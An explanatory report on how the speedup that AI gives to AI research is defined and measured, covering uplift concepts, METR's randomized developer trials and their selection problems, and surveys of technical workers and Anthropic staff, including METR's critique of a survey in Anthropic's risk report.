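# Measuring and extrapolating how much AI already speeds up AI research

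## What it means for AI to speed up AI research

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do this work at the frontier. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of it, but AI systems now do some of it too. In 1964, the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion" by designing better machines. Whether anything like that has begun depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, which is hard to determine precisely.

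### What the work consists of

Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mix of training data would make a model better at long proofs. The team has to decide to try the idea, write the code, assemble the data, train a few small models with and without the change, and work out whether any difference is real or noise. If the gain holds up at larger sizes, the team adds the change to the recipe for the next large training run, which can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this cycle into much the same stages. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is more detailed, listing more than sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. The stages depend on one another, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) points out that a failure in any of them can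 hold up the whole cycle.

Most frontier companies split this work between two jobs (Toner, Beers and colleagues, *When AI Builds AI*, 2026). Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write and debug the code, keep experiments running and build datasets. In practice the jobs overlap.

By 2026 AI was helping with most of these tasks, especially the engineers' work. As of May, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, according to *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, the company's coding agent (a program that plans, writes and runs code with little supervision). OpenAI's agents also monitor training runs and troubleshoot research infrastructure.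 *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in November that they do well at monitoring runs but struggle with core software engineering. Language models also grade other models' answers, filter training data and build the practice environments in which newer models learn by trial and reward. People still make most of the decisions. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote between January and August, and Anthropic finds Claude weakest at judging which goals to pursue.

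### One company, four numbers

*Uplift* is the factor by which AI multiplies the speed or output of some work. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, and 2x means that the work goes twice as fast. A figure like "3x" is informative only if we know which work it describes, because uplift is usually larger for writing code than for the whole process of producing a finished model.

The company's AI triples the speed at which its staff write and fix software, a *coding uplift* of 3x. Before AI, its researchers spent half of a 40-hour week on code and the other half reading, thinking, meeting and interpreting results. The AI doesn't help with that second half. The 20 hours of coding now take a little under 7, while the other 20 hours of work still take 20. Researchers can therefore do the old week's work in about 27 hours, so the *researcher uplift*, the speedup across everything a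 researcher does, is 1.5x.

*Software progress* means improvement in algorithms, data and training methods that gets more capability from the same computing power. If AI makes researchers work 1.5 times as fast, they would like to run 1.5 times as many experiments, but the company has the same number of chips, so software progress speeds up by less, say 1.25x. The *pace of progress*, meaning the rate at which the company's models gain capability from all causes, speeds up by less again, say 1.17x, because part of it comes from growth in the computing power used for training, which the AI did not cause.

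(Those last two figures apply rough constants from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay by an AI safety research group about Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. Other constants that the essay finds somewhat plausible would put the speedup of software progress anywhere from about 1.13x to 1.33x.)

The figures 3x, 1.5x, 1.25x and 1.17x all describe one company in one month. Someone who quotes 3x and someone who quotes 1.17x may seem to disagree even if they accept the same facts. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, similarly argues that Anthropic could have a researcher uplift above 2x while its overall pace remained well short of doubled, since the pace depends on computing power as well as on people.

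### Faster people and more people

Researcher uplift is also called serial labour uplift. Redwood Research defines it using an imaginary trade in which a company gives up all its AI assistance and, in return, everyone on the staff works X times faster at everything, including meetings. The company's serial uplift is the X at which it would be indifferent to the trade. *Parallel* uplift is defined the same way, except that instead of faster staff the company gets X times as many people, with the same spread of skills and the same knowledge of the company.

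A tenfold parallel uplift is worth much less than a tenfold serial one, because some steps must wait for the results of others. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of extra engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they have to find, implement and test improvements, probably over several rounds, and those rounds take time however many people work on them. Engineers who all worked ten times faster would finish each round sooner, although they would still have to wait for machines.

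AI assistance can resemble either a faster researcher or additional researchers. An agent that takes a minute to write a script a researcher is waiting for makes that researcher faster. Twenty agents that try twenty variants overnight are more like new colleagues, though someone has to review their output. The wording of a survey question can therefore change which kind of uplift the answer describes. METR (2026) asked technical workers how many months they would have needed to deliver last month's value without AI, which is a question about serial uplift. It also asked how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, which is about parallel uplift.

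### Speed and value

When some tasks take less time, people change what they do, and this creates a gap between how much faster tasks go (*speed uplift*) and how much more useful work results (*value uplift*). A short note on task substitution by METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer with an eight-hour day. Before AI, a document takes one hour and a pull request (a packaged change to a program, ready for colleagues to review) takes five. With AI, each takes one hour. The engineer wants a balance of the two, so the value of a day's work is set at the square root of (documents × pull requests). The best plan in both cases is to split the day evenly, which yields 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request without AI, and 4 of each with it.

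How much has AI helped? The old day's work would now take 4.8 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 1.67x. The new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, an uplift of 3x. The value of the day has gone from about 1.79 to 4, which is 2.24x. METR argues that under some simplifying assumptions this order always holds:

$$\text{uplift on old tasks} \le \text{uplift in value} \le \text{uplift on new tasks}$$

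The main assumption is that people divide their time to get the most value and know how much AI helps with each task. In practice, people often don't know this, and then the order may not hold.

Speed on new tasks overstates the benefit of AI because the new tasks include things that nobody would have done by hand. METR calls a task that someone takes on only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". An example might be an interactive dashboard for a researcher's data, which is slow to build without AI, quick to build with it, and of little importance to the project. Speed on old tasks understates the benefit because it leaves out the gain from shifting time to work that AI has made faster. The 1.5x for the invented company above held the week's tasks fixed, so the company's value uplift would probably be a little higher.

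### Two ways to estimate

A *measured effect* is an estimate of what AI changed, based on comparing work done with AI to the same work done without it. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without AI. Nobody can observe it directly, because the same person cannot do the same task for the first time twice, so researchers have to use a stand-in. They can forbid AI on randomly chosen tasks, ask people to imagine the past month without it, or look up what the company achieved before it had such tools. The quality of the estimate depends largely on the stand-in. A company's records from 2023, for instance, differ from those of 2026 for many reasons besides AI, including more chips, different staff and other products.

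In *trend extrapolation*, a forecaster fits a curve to past values of some quantity and extends it. Epoch AI calls this the bread and butter of AI forecasting and observes that it works well enough to count as state of the art. Unlike measuring an effect, it does not require a counterfactual. The forecaster also does not need to know why the curve rises, but whatever produced the past values has to keep operating in much the same way.

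The two methods can give different answers about the same company. Suppose the invented company's models gain 7 points a year on some capability index for three years, before AI does much of the work. In the fourth year, the staff use AI for everything they can, and the models gain 7 points again. An analyst who extrapolates the trend sees no change in its slope, concludes that AI has made no difference, and forecasts another 7 points for year five. A colleague measures the effect of AI on the pace of progress and gets 1.17x.

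Both have their data right. The easiest ideas had run out, so without AI the company would have gained only 6 points in the fourth year instead of 7. The straight line doesn't show this because it compares the company with its own past, while the measured effect compares it with the same company without AI. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake. If the company had bought twice as many chips in year four and gained 10 points, the line would have bent upward, and the analyst might have credited AI with a jump that came mostly from the chips.

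Neither number is enough to forecast year five. The forecast of 7 points is too low if the AI improves faster than the remaining ideas get harder, and too high if the AI stalls. The first three years of the curve can't show which will happen, because AI was not yet doing enough to affect them noticeably. The 1.17x figure doesn't help much either, because it applies to the AI of year four.

### The common yardsticks

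*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gains from software progress. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* defines its growth between two models as the factor by which developers would have had to increase the older model's training compute to match the newer model using the older model's algorithms. If the newer model uses twice the training compute, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

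*Experiment compute* is the computing power researchers use for testing ideas rather than for the final training run. Making researchers faster does not increase it. In the invented company, researchers queued for chips because there was not enough experiment compute.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. A single test is of little use for tracking progress over the long run, because weak models fail all of it and strong ones soon pass all of it. Epoch AI tracks the highest ECI score over time and measures progress in points per year. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview distinguishes the company's internal version of the index, called AECI here, from the public one.

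A model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long a skilled human needs. According to Understanding AI, METR hired programmers and timed them; they took about eight hours on one task, which was to speed up a trading tool with custom code for graphics chips. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the model works for eight hours. Nor does it mean that the model can do half of all eight-hour jobs, since METR (2026) warns that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude.

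### Why the number matters

Faster AI research would leave everyone less time to notice and respond to new capabilities. Toner and colleagues add that as AI does more of the research, the people in charge are likely to understand less of it. Some companies have written the rate of acceleration into their safety rules. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) summarizes a threshold in Anthropic's policy as roughly a doubling of the overall pace of progress, plausibly caused by AI. A count of code or a survey about coding speed cannot by itself show whether the company has reached that threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used extensive non-public company data to estimate the acceleration.

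Forecasts also depend on this number, sometimes heavily. One common milestone is the *Automated Coder*, the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI for coding. In April 2026, the Redwood Research essay gave a median estimate of four years until that milestone and guessed that researcher uplift at Anthropic was about 1.55x. If the true uplift had turned out to be 4x, the essay's estimate would have dropped to about 1.3 years.

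## Controlled trials with programmers

The most direct way to learn what AI changes is a *randomized controlled trial*, which randomly allows people to use AI on some tasks and forbids it on others. Apart from access to AI, the two sets of tasks differ only by chance, and with enough tasks those differences average out.

Early trials found large gains. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked programmers to write a web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those who had GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, finished about 56% faster. But few programmers spend most of their time writing basic web servers, and the model's training data probably included many examples. In a later trial of 4,867 developers doing their ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, AI raised the number of tasks they completed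 by 26%. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), junior developers got most of that gain, while senior developers who knew their code well got little or none. The number of completed tasks is also easy to inflate by splitting one job into several tasks.

### The early-2025 trial

From February to June 2025, METR ran a trial to test AI on real work without relying on a count of output. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. METR recruited 16 developers who maintain open-source software, meaning programs whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

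Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, splitting anything longer than two hours into pieces where possible. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was allowed, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time but are now long out of date. When AI was disallowed, they could not use any generative AI. Developers recorded their screens and reported their hours, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for. Because the tasks were listed before the coin flip, nobody could make AI look faster by writing wordier code or cutting the work into smaller pieces.

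The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, was 2% to 39% longer.

That 19% isn't a simple ratio of averages. The coin happened to put slightly harder tasks on the AI side (developers had forecast 116 minutes by hand for those, against 106 for the others), and the raw averages differed by 34%. METR corrected for this by fitting the equation

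$$\log T = \alpha + \beta \cdot \text{AI} + \delta \log F + \varepsilon$$

where $T$ is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not, $F$ is the developer's forecast for doing the task by hand, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The effect of AI on time is $e^{\beta}-1$, which came out at +19%.

The slowdown held up under most of METR's checks. It was 21% among developers who finished everything they had committed to. On tasks with usable screen recordings, it was 25% when timed from the recordings and 24% when based on the developers' own reports. METR found three cases of AI use in 54 recordings of AI-disallowed work. However, the study had only 16 developers, the low end of the confidence interval is close to no effect, and a quarter of the developers were not slower with AI.

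METR examined 21 possible explanations and found some evidence for five of them. The developers knew their code so well that AI had little to add. The projects were big and complicated, and the AI lacked the maintainers' unwritten knowledge, such as which odd line of code exists to support an old version. Its output was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw everything away and did it by hand. Finally, the developers expected too much of the AI, so they may have kept using it when it was slowing them down.

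Lack of practice is a sixth possible explanation, but the data are thin once we divide developers by experience. Only one developer appeared to have more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and that person was about 25% faster with AI. After METR published the paper, a second developer said they had misreported their experience and also had more than 50 hours. That developer had been slower with AI, and adding their tasks reduced the group's speedup from 25% to roughly zero.

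### What the developers believed

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. That estimate implies an uplift of 1.25x, but the measured uplift was 0.84x, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. METR also described the trial to 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning, whose predictions were even further off, at time savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

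These developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6, where 1 would be perfect). They overestimated how much time AI would save overall, but they could tell which tasks it would help with most. The slowdown shrank steadily as the savings they expected grew, and AI did not slow them down on the third of tasks where they expected the largest savings.

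One possible reason is that work with AI feels easier, and people mistake ease for speed. Some developers said it took less effort, though others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial ended. The gap is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how much AI speeds them up, but we can't use its size to correct surveys in 2026. Kwa thinks the error came partly from inexperience with AI, which would not apply to the staff of an AI company.

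### The second attempt

In August 2025 METR began a new trial with newer tools and more people. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial and METR's decision to change its design. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and together the 57 worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. As before, the developers listed their tasks in advance and METR randomized them. METR now paid the developers $50 an hour.

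| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Same change as uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

The table is not enough to conclude that AI went from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speedup in under a year. Both late-2025 intervals include zero, and the first two rows do not compare the same people, because the ten returning developers are only some of the original 16. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complains that people were sharing the 18% as a new finding, which it isn't.

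The bigger problem is which developers and tasks entered the trial. METR (2026) lists several problems, the most serious being that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. The lower pay probably added to this reluctance, though METR's interviews suggested that higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

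Other problems arose after tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Some said that the quality of the finished work differed between the two conditions, so the times were not quite comparable. By late 2025, many developers had switched to agents. When a developer starts an agent on one task and works on another while waiting, there is no obvious way to measure how long the first task took. Counting the wait makes AI look slow, and leaving it out requires deciding how to divide the developer's time between the tasks.

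METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It based this largely on conversations with the developers, and called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a slightly stronger claim, that the new data suggest a material acceleration, but it also calls the method unreliable.

### How withheld tasks lower the estimate

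An invented example shows how much damage a few missing tasks can do. A developer has ten tasks for the week:

| Tasks | Hours each by hand | Hours each with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 6 small fixes in familiar code | 2 | 2 |
| 2 new features | 4 | 3 |
| 2 moves of old code to a new library | 10 | 2 |

By hand the week takes 40 hours. With AI it takes 22, which is 45% less time and an uplift of 1.82x.

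When the developer hears about the trial, they can safely submit the small fixes, since AI makes no difference to them. But each big move they submit has a 50% chance of taking ten hours by hand instead of two with AI, so they leave both out. The eight remaining tasks take 20 hours by hand and 18 with AI, so a perfectly run trial on them would find a 10% saving and an uplift of 1.11x.

(METR's equation works with logarithms and so gives a long task no more weight than a short one. Calculated that way, the saving drops from 32% to 7%, which is much the same story.)

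The coin was fair and the developer reported every hour honestly. Recruiting a thousand more developers who behave like this would only narrow the confidence interval around 10%.

Unfinished tasks have a similar effect. Suppose the developer submits all ten tasks but abandons the big moves whenever the coin flip rules out AI. Over many such weeks, the finished tasks average 2.2 hours with AI allowed and 2.5 hours without, so AI seems to save 12%. Adjusting for the forecasts corrects only a small part of this underestimate. The calculation also leaves out a colleague who declines to take part because they rely on AI for nearly everything.

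This selection lowers the measured speedup only if developers can tell in advance which tasks AI will help with, and the early-2025 trial is evidence that they can. METR therefore regards its late-2025 figures as a likely lower bound. It says the selection seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But it also says the missing developers are probably the heaviest users of AI, who may be the ones we most want to know about.

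### How much could the missing data matter?

After METR released its data, an outside blogger tried to estimate the bias. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a 6% time saving when pooling all developers. AI saved 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that it would save them at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. In a separate model that let the effect vary by developer, the largest saving for any developer was 25%.

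TFD then adjusts for missing data by assuming that half of all tasks are missing and that AI's saving on them would have been 7 percentage points larger, the difference between 12% and 5%. Averaging the observed and missing tasks gives a saving of around 10%. TFD also assumes that half the developers are missing and that all of them resemble the developer in the sample whom AI sped up most. This gives a saving of a little under 30% for the missing developers, including their own missing tasks. Averaging the two halves of the developers gives about 20%.

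TFD chose these assumptions to lean towards a high answer and does not offer 20% as a best guess. It chose the one-hour cutoff, for example, partly because that widened the gap between the two kinds of task. But the true figure could still be higher, because the method fills the gaps with the most favorable cases that people submitted, and they may have held back more favorable ones. One of METR's participants described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, a saving of 90%. In the invented week above, the same kind of reasoning would assume that AI saves a quarter of the time on the two big moves, as it does on the new features, when it actually saves four fifths.

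The reanalysis does show that the trial's own data contain no sign of an enormous speedup. If AI was doubling these developers' speed in late 2025, most of the effect must have been in work that METR never saw. That could be true, and no analysis of this dataset can settle it.

### Other designs and what they cost

In a *fixed-task* trial, researchers give every developer the same assignment, so developers can't skew the result by holding back certain tasks. This makes the trial less realistic. The early-2025 result seems to have depended on developers working in code they had known for years, whereas an assigned task is unfamiliar. The result of a fixed-task trial also applies only to the assigned task, as with the web server in 2023.

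In a *short, intense* trial, people still do their own work, but only for a few days. Someone who won't give up AI for half of their work over several months might do so for a few days at a good rate. METR thinks this design, possibly with higher pay, would improve compliance. The early-2025 trial covered roughly 490 hours of work, or about $74,000 at $150 an hour, and its interval was still wide, from 2% to 39%. A few days is also too short for long projects, where agents may help most.

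METR could also *randomize by person*, so that each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks. But more people would refuse to join, because those who dislike doing half their work without AI would dislike doing all of it that way even more. The estimate would also be much noisier. When each task is randomized separately, every developer works both with and without AI, so differences in speed between developers matter less. With 57 developers split into groups of 28 and 29, a few unusually fast people in one group could hide a real effect or create the appearance of one.

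Another approach is to compare companies that adopt AI at different times, without random assignment. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms to compare those that had adopted coding assistants or agents with those that had not yet done so. This design doesn't require anyone to work without AI against their will, but firms choose when to adopt, and early adopters may differ in other ways. The study found that AI raised coding productivity but that output rose by less. With agents, this was because the extra code piled up in review, where reviewers took longer and sent more of the code back. A trial that times one developer on one task can miss this kind of delay, because a busy reviewer holds up everyone's work, including code written without AI.

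### A trial on machine-learning work

By late 2026 METR had tried to get around the refusal problem by giving everyone AI and varying which model they got. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a METR pilot by Bravansky and Mahamud, randomly assigned people to Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active human time to make the same fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further on new data, run faster. This task is much closer to the work of an engineer at an AI company than fixing bugs in an open-source library is.

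People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight, a speedup of 1.8x. Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so this figure isn't comparable to the uplift measured in the earlier trials. Fable 5's speedup over working by hand would be 1.8x if Opus 4.6 made no difference on this task, and about 2.7x if Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast. The pilot also covered only a single task with a clear numerical goal, and participants did not have to decide whether a faster script was worth having.

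An unplanned experiment gave a very different result. On June 12, 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and developers who had been using it fell back mostly on Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard compared their work before and after the cutoff. The rate at which they got code merged into their projects barely changed, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026).

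The two findings may not conflict. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, so the developers in June probably lost less than the gap METR measured. Merged code also has to pass review, and if review was already the bottleneck, as Chen and Stratton's results suggest, writing code faster or slower would have little effect on how much was merged. The June comparison is also not randomized, so other things may have changed in those weeks. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a 1.8x speedup on one well-defined task produces 1.8 times as much finished work.

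### Open-source maintenance and work at an AI company

METR ran the early-2025 trial partly to learn when AI might start to speed up AI research, and when it called for volunteers it stated a preference for projects relevant to that research. Like the projects in the trial, AI companies have experienced engineers who work on large codebases, and a subtle bug in a training run can be at least as expensive as one in a popular library.

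But the trials cover only part of a researcher's job. The early-2025 trial used bounded programming tasks, mostly under two hours long, and the developers said these tasks were smaller than their usual work. It left out reviewing other people's code and discussing designs, and it had no equivalent of choosing an experiment, waiting for chips or working out what a result means. Kwa assumes that coding takes up about half of a researcher's time, roughly the middle of the answers he got when he asked people. With that split, the returning developers' 1.22x coding uplift would give a researcher uplift of only 1.10x.

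Some of the other differences suggest that AI would help more at an AI company. METR says its early-2025 results are consistent with large speedups on small new projects and in unfamiliar code. Research involves a good deal of both, since people write many scripts for a single experiment. In the late-2025 trial, however, the estimated speedup was smaller for new recruits (4%) than for veterans (18%), even though the recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The intervals overlap so much that this could easily be chance, or the two groups may have kept different kinds of tasks out of the trial.

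Staff at AI companies also get the newest models early and have had a lot of practice with agents. This is another reason to expect a larger effect there, but it would also make the effect harder to measure with this kind of trial. In 2025, open-source developers were already turning down $50 an hour to avoid working without AI. OpenAI, where nearly everyone uses Codex, would probably find it even harder to recruit people willing to do half their work without AI, and it would have to accept slower work from them during the trial.

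## What researchers report about their own speed

If people won't give up AI for a trial, researchers can ask them how much it helps. A survey costs little to run, can cover all of a person's work, and can reach staff who use models outsiders have never seen. But respondents have to imagine the work they would have done without AI.

### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. It published the results in May.

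METR asked respondents one question about speed, or how much longer their tasks would take without AI. It also asked three questions about value, or how much more useful their work had become according to them, their team or their leadership. Two of these were the questions about months and copies described earlier, and the third was about the fraction of the value that would remain without AI.

The median answer was 3x for speed and ranged from 1.4x to 2x across the three value questions. METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent put the uplift at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and expected 2.5x in March 2027.

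METR expected speed to come out higher than value, and was surprised that the gap wasn't larger. A single low-value task can greatly raise the speed figure. Suppose someone spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long without it. The week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI, so the speed uplift is 3.9x, even if the website hardly matters.

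It is harder to explain why respondents' answers differed noticeably between how much value they would have produced without AI and how long they would have needed to match last month's work. Someone who would have produced half as much value without AI should also need two months to do the same work. About two thirds of respondents triggered at least one of METR's checks for odd answers, although some checks flagged things as minor as a skipped question, and METR removed only 10 people.

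METR found its respondents through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, and they may have had unusual views about AI. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed an uplift of at least 10x on two or more value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. A third seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this person had gained more in quantity than in value.

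METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. They knew that developers in the early-2025 trial had overestimated AI's effect on their speed, and knowing this may have made their answers more accurate or led them to overcorrect. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. This is consistent with AI providing a large benefit, but METR considers it weak evidence because METR had to rely on an AI model's guesses about salaries and because much of the benefit goes to employers. METR suggests a version of the question in which some respondents actually lose their AI tools for a month.

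### Anthropic's surveys of its staff

Anthropic has repeatedly asked its employees how much its models help them. The published answers, along with some less formal ones, look like a steep upward trend:

| Date | Who answered | Answer | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5x | Productivity |
| About September 2025 | Anthropic employees | 1.25x | Treated by forecasters as coding uplift |
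| November 2025, with Opus 4.5 | Fewer than 20 heavy users | Median 2x, mean above 3x | Productivity |
| February 2026, with Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | Median 2x, mean 2.5x, range 1.3x to 8x | Productivity |
| March 2026, with Mythos Preview | 130 staff | 4x | Productivity or output |
| Autumn 2026, with internal models | Staff, informally | About 12x | "Uplift" |

The first row comes from The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use the 1.25x as the starting point for their forecasts at the AI Futures Project. They describe a rise from 1.25x to 4x over the seven months ending in April 2026.

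Anthropic conducted the 130-person poll through Slack in March and published the result in April. The Decoder describes the 4x figure as a median, while the forecasters describe it as a *geometric mean*, which is the *n*th root of the product of all *n* answers. A geometric mean gives less weight to very high answers than an ordinary average does. For answers of 2x and 8x, the geometric mean is 4x and the ordinary average is 5x.

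These surveys probably did not all measure the same thing. Some covered a handful of heavy users and others a broad group, and they reported different kinds of averages. When the 4x figure was published, Redwood Research complained that Anthropic had not published the question or said how long people spent answering it. Anthropic released some further details with its next model, Opus 4.7. "Productivity uplift" could mean serial or parallel uplift, as defined earlier. It could also mean how much slower last week's work would have been without AI, or even express the share of work that AI does. METR guesses that Anthropic's respondents overestimate because they think about how long their current tasks would take by hand.

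The 12x figure has even less documentation. Cotra attributes it to informal self-reports from staff about their use of internal models. It is hard to reconcile with a survey in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026). For tasks that suit AI well, 59% of Anthropic staff said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. The other 41% of staff therefore reported less than a 4x speedup even on these tasks, and their whole job can't have sped up by more than that. The sample may have included people who do no research, and the internal models may be much better, but the 12x figure does not describe everyone at the company.

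Anthropic has treated the surveys with some caution. It wrote in the Mythos Preview system card that it took the 4x figure seriously and that the figure matched its own experience. By the time it published *When AI builds itself*, it thought the true number was a bit lower, The Decoder reports. In a February 2026 podcast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that coding models provided a total speedup of 15–20%. The median answer in the staff survey that month was 2x. Both figures could be right, since Amodei may have meant the company's overall progress.

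### The survey in the February 2026 risk report

Anthropic also used the February survey to judge whether Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating research, which its risk report called very unlikely. The model had done so well on most of the company's automated tests of autonomy that those tests could no longer rule out much, so Anthropic relied mainly on the answers of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

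The criticisms in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* apply to many similar surveys. METR rated two of the problems as significant. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so people who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as people who thought it was 45%. METR also doubted, given its experience with developers in 2025, that staff could judge the question well, especially how much a model they had not used for long could improve with better tools.

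METR considered the small sample and the framing minor problems. The survey's title referred to the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and the key table had a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Staff may have taken this wording as a hint to give reassuring answers. Anthropic also followed up with the five people who initially gave a higher probability than the lowest option, but not with the others. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure, but thought that following up only on the worrying answers could bias the results.

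Anthropic then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct this and dropped the objection from the updated version, but kept most of its other criticisms.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. These included its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field. It recommended that Anthropic survey more people, word the questions neutrally and let respondents enter any percentage.

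The framing problem here probably lowered the answers, whereas most critics think answers about productivity are too high. We therefore can't adjust everything staff report about AI downward by the same amount.

### Why it is hard to imagine working without AI

One difficulty is that people's tasks have changed. According to The AI Report, staff in Anthropic's August 2025 survey used Claude in 60% of their work and would not otherwise have done 27% of that assisted work, or roughly a sixth of everything they did. If they estimate how long this year's tasks would take by hand, they include work they would have skipped.

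People asked how much AI speeds them up may also think mainly of the tasks where they use it. METR (2026) estimated time savings from 5,305 transcripts of coding-agent sessions by seven of its technical staff. It used a language model to estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and compared this with the time the staff spent. The savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x across the seven people. These figures cover only tasks on which they used the agent, so AI probably sped up their work as a whole by less.

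Waiting causes a different kind of error. Suppose a researcher hands an agent a task that used to take three hours. The researcher spends 15 minutes writing instructions, waits 90 minutes while the agent works, and spends 30 minutes checking the result. The researcher remembers 45 minutes of effort and reports a 4x speedup, but the result arrived after two and a quarter hours, which is 1.33x. If the researcher did other work at full efficiency during the wait, 4x is fair. If constant switching halved their productivity during the wait, they lost another 45 minutes, so the task took 90 minutes of work and the speedup is 2x. Few people keep track of how much they get done while waiting, and it gets harder when several agents run at once.

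Researchers' estimates of their own speedup are also less reliable when they haven't worked without AI for a long time. The Decoder quotes an Anthropic employee who had not written any code themselves for about five months. Such a person may still remember how the old work felt, but they have no recent experience of how long today's tasks would take by hand. They may also have become slower at coding by hand. If so, asking how fast they would work if they lost AI tomorrow should get a different answer from asking how fast they would work if they had never had it.

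### Does a constant bias cancel out?

Lifland and colleagues accept that employees answering Anthropic's surveys probably overestimate their coding uplift. They argue that the growth in the answers is still informative unless the bias has grown a lot, just as a bathroom scale that always reads 10% too high still shows the right percentage change in weight.

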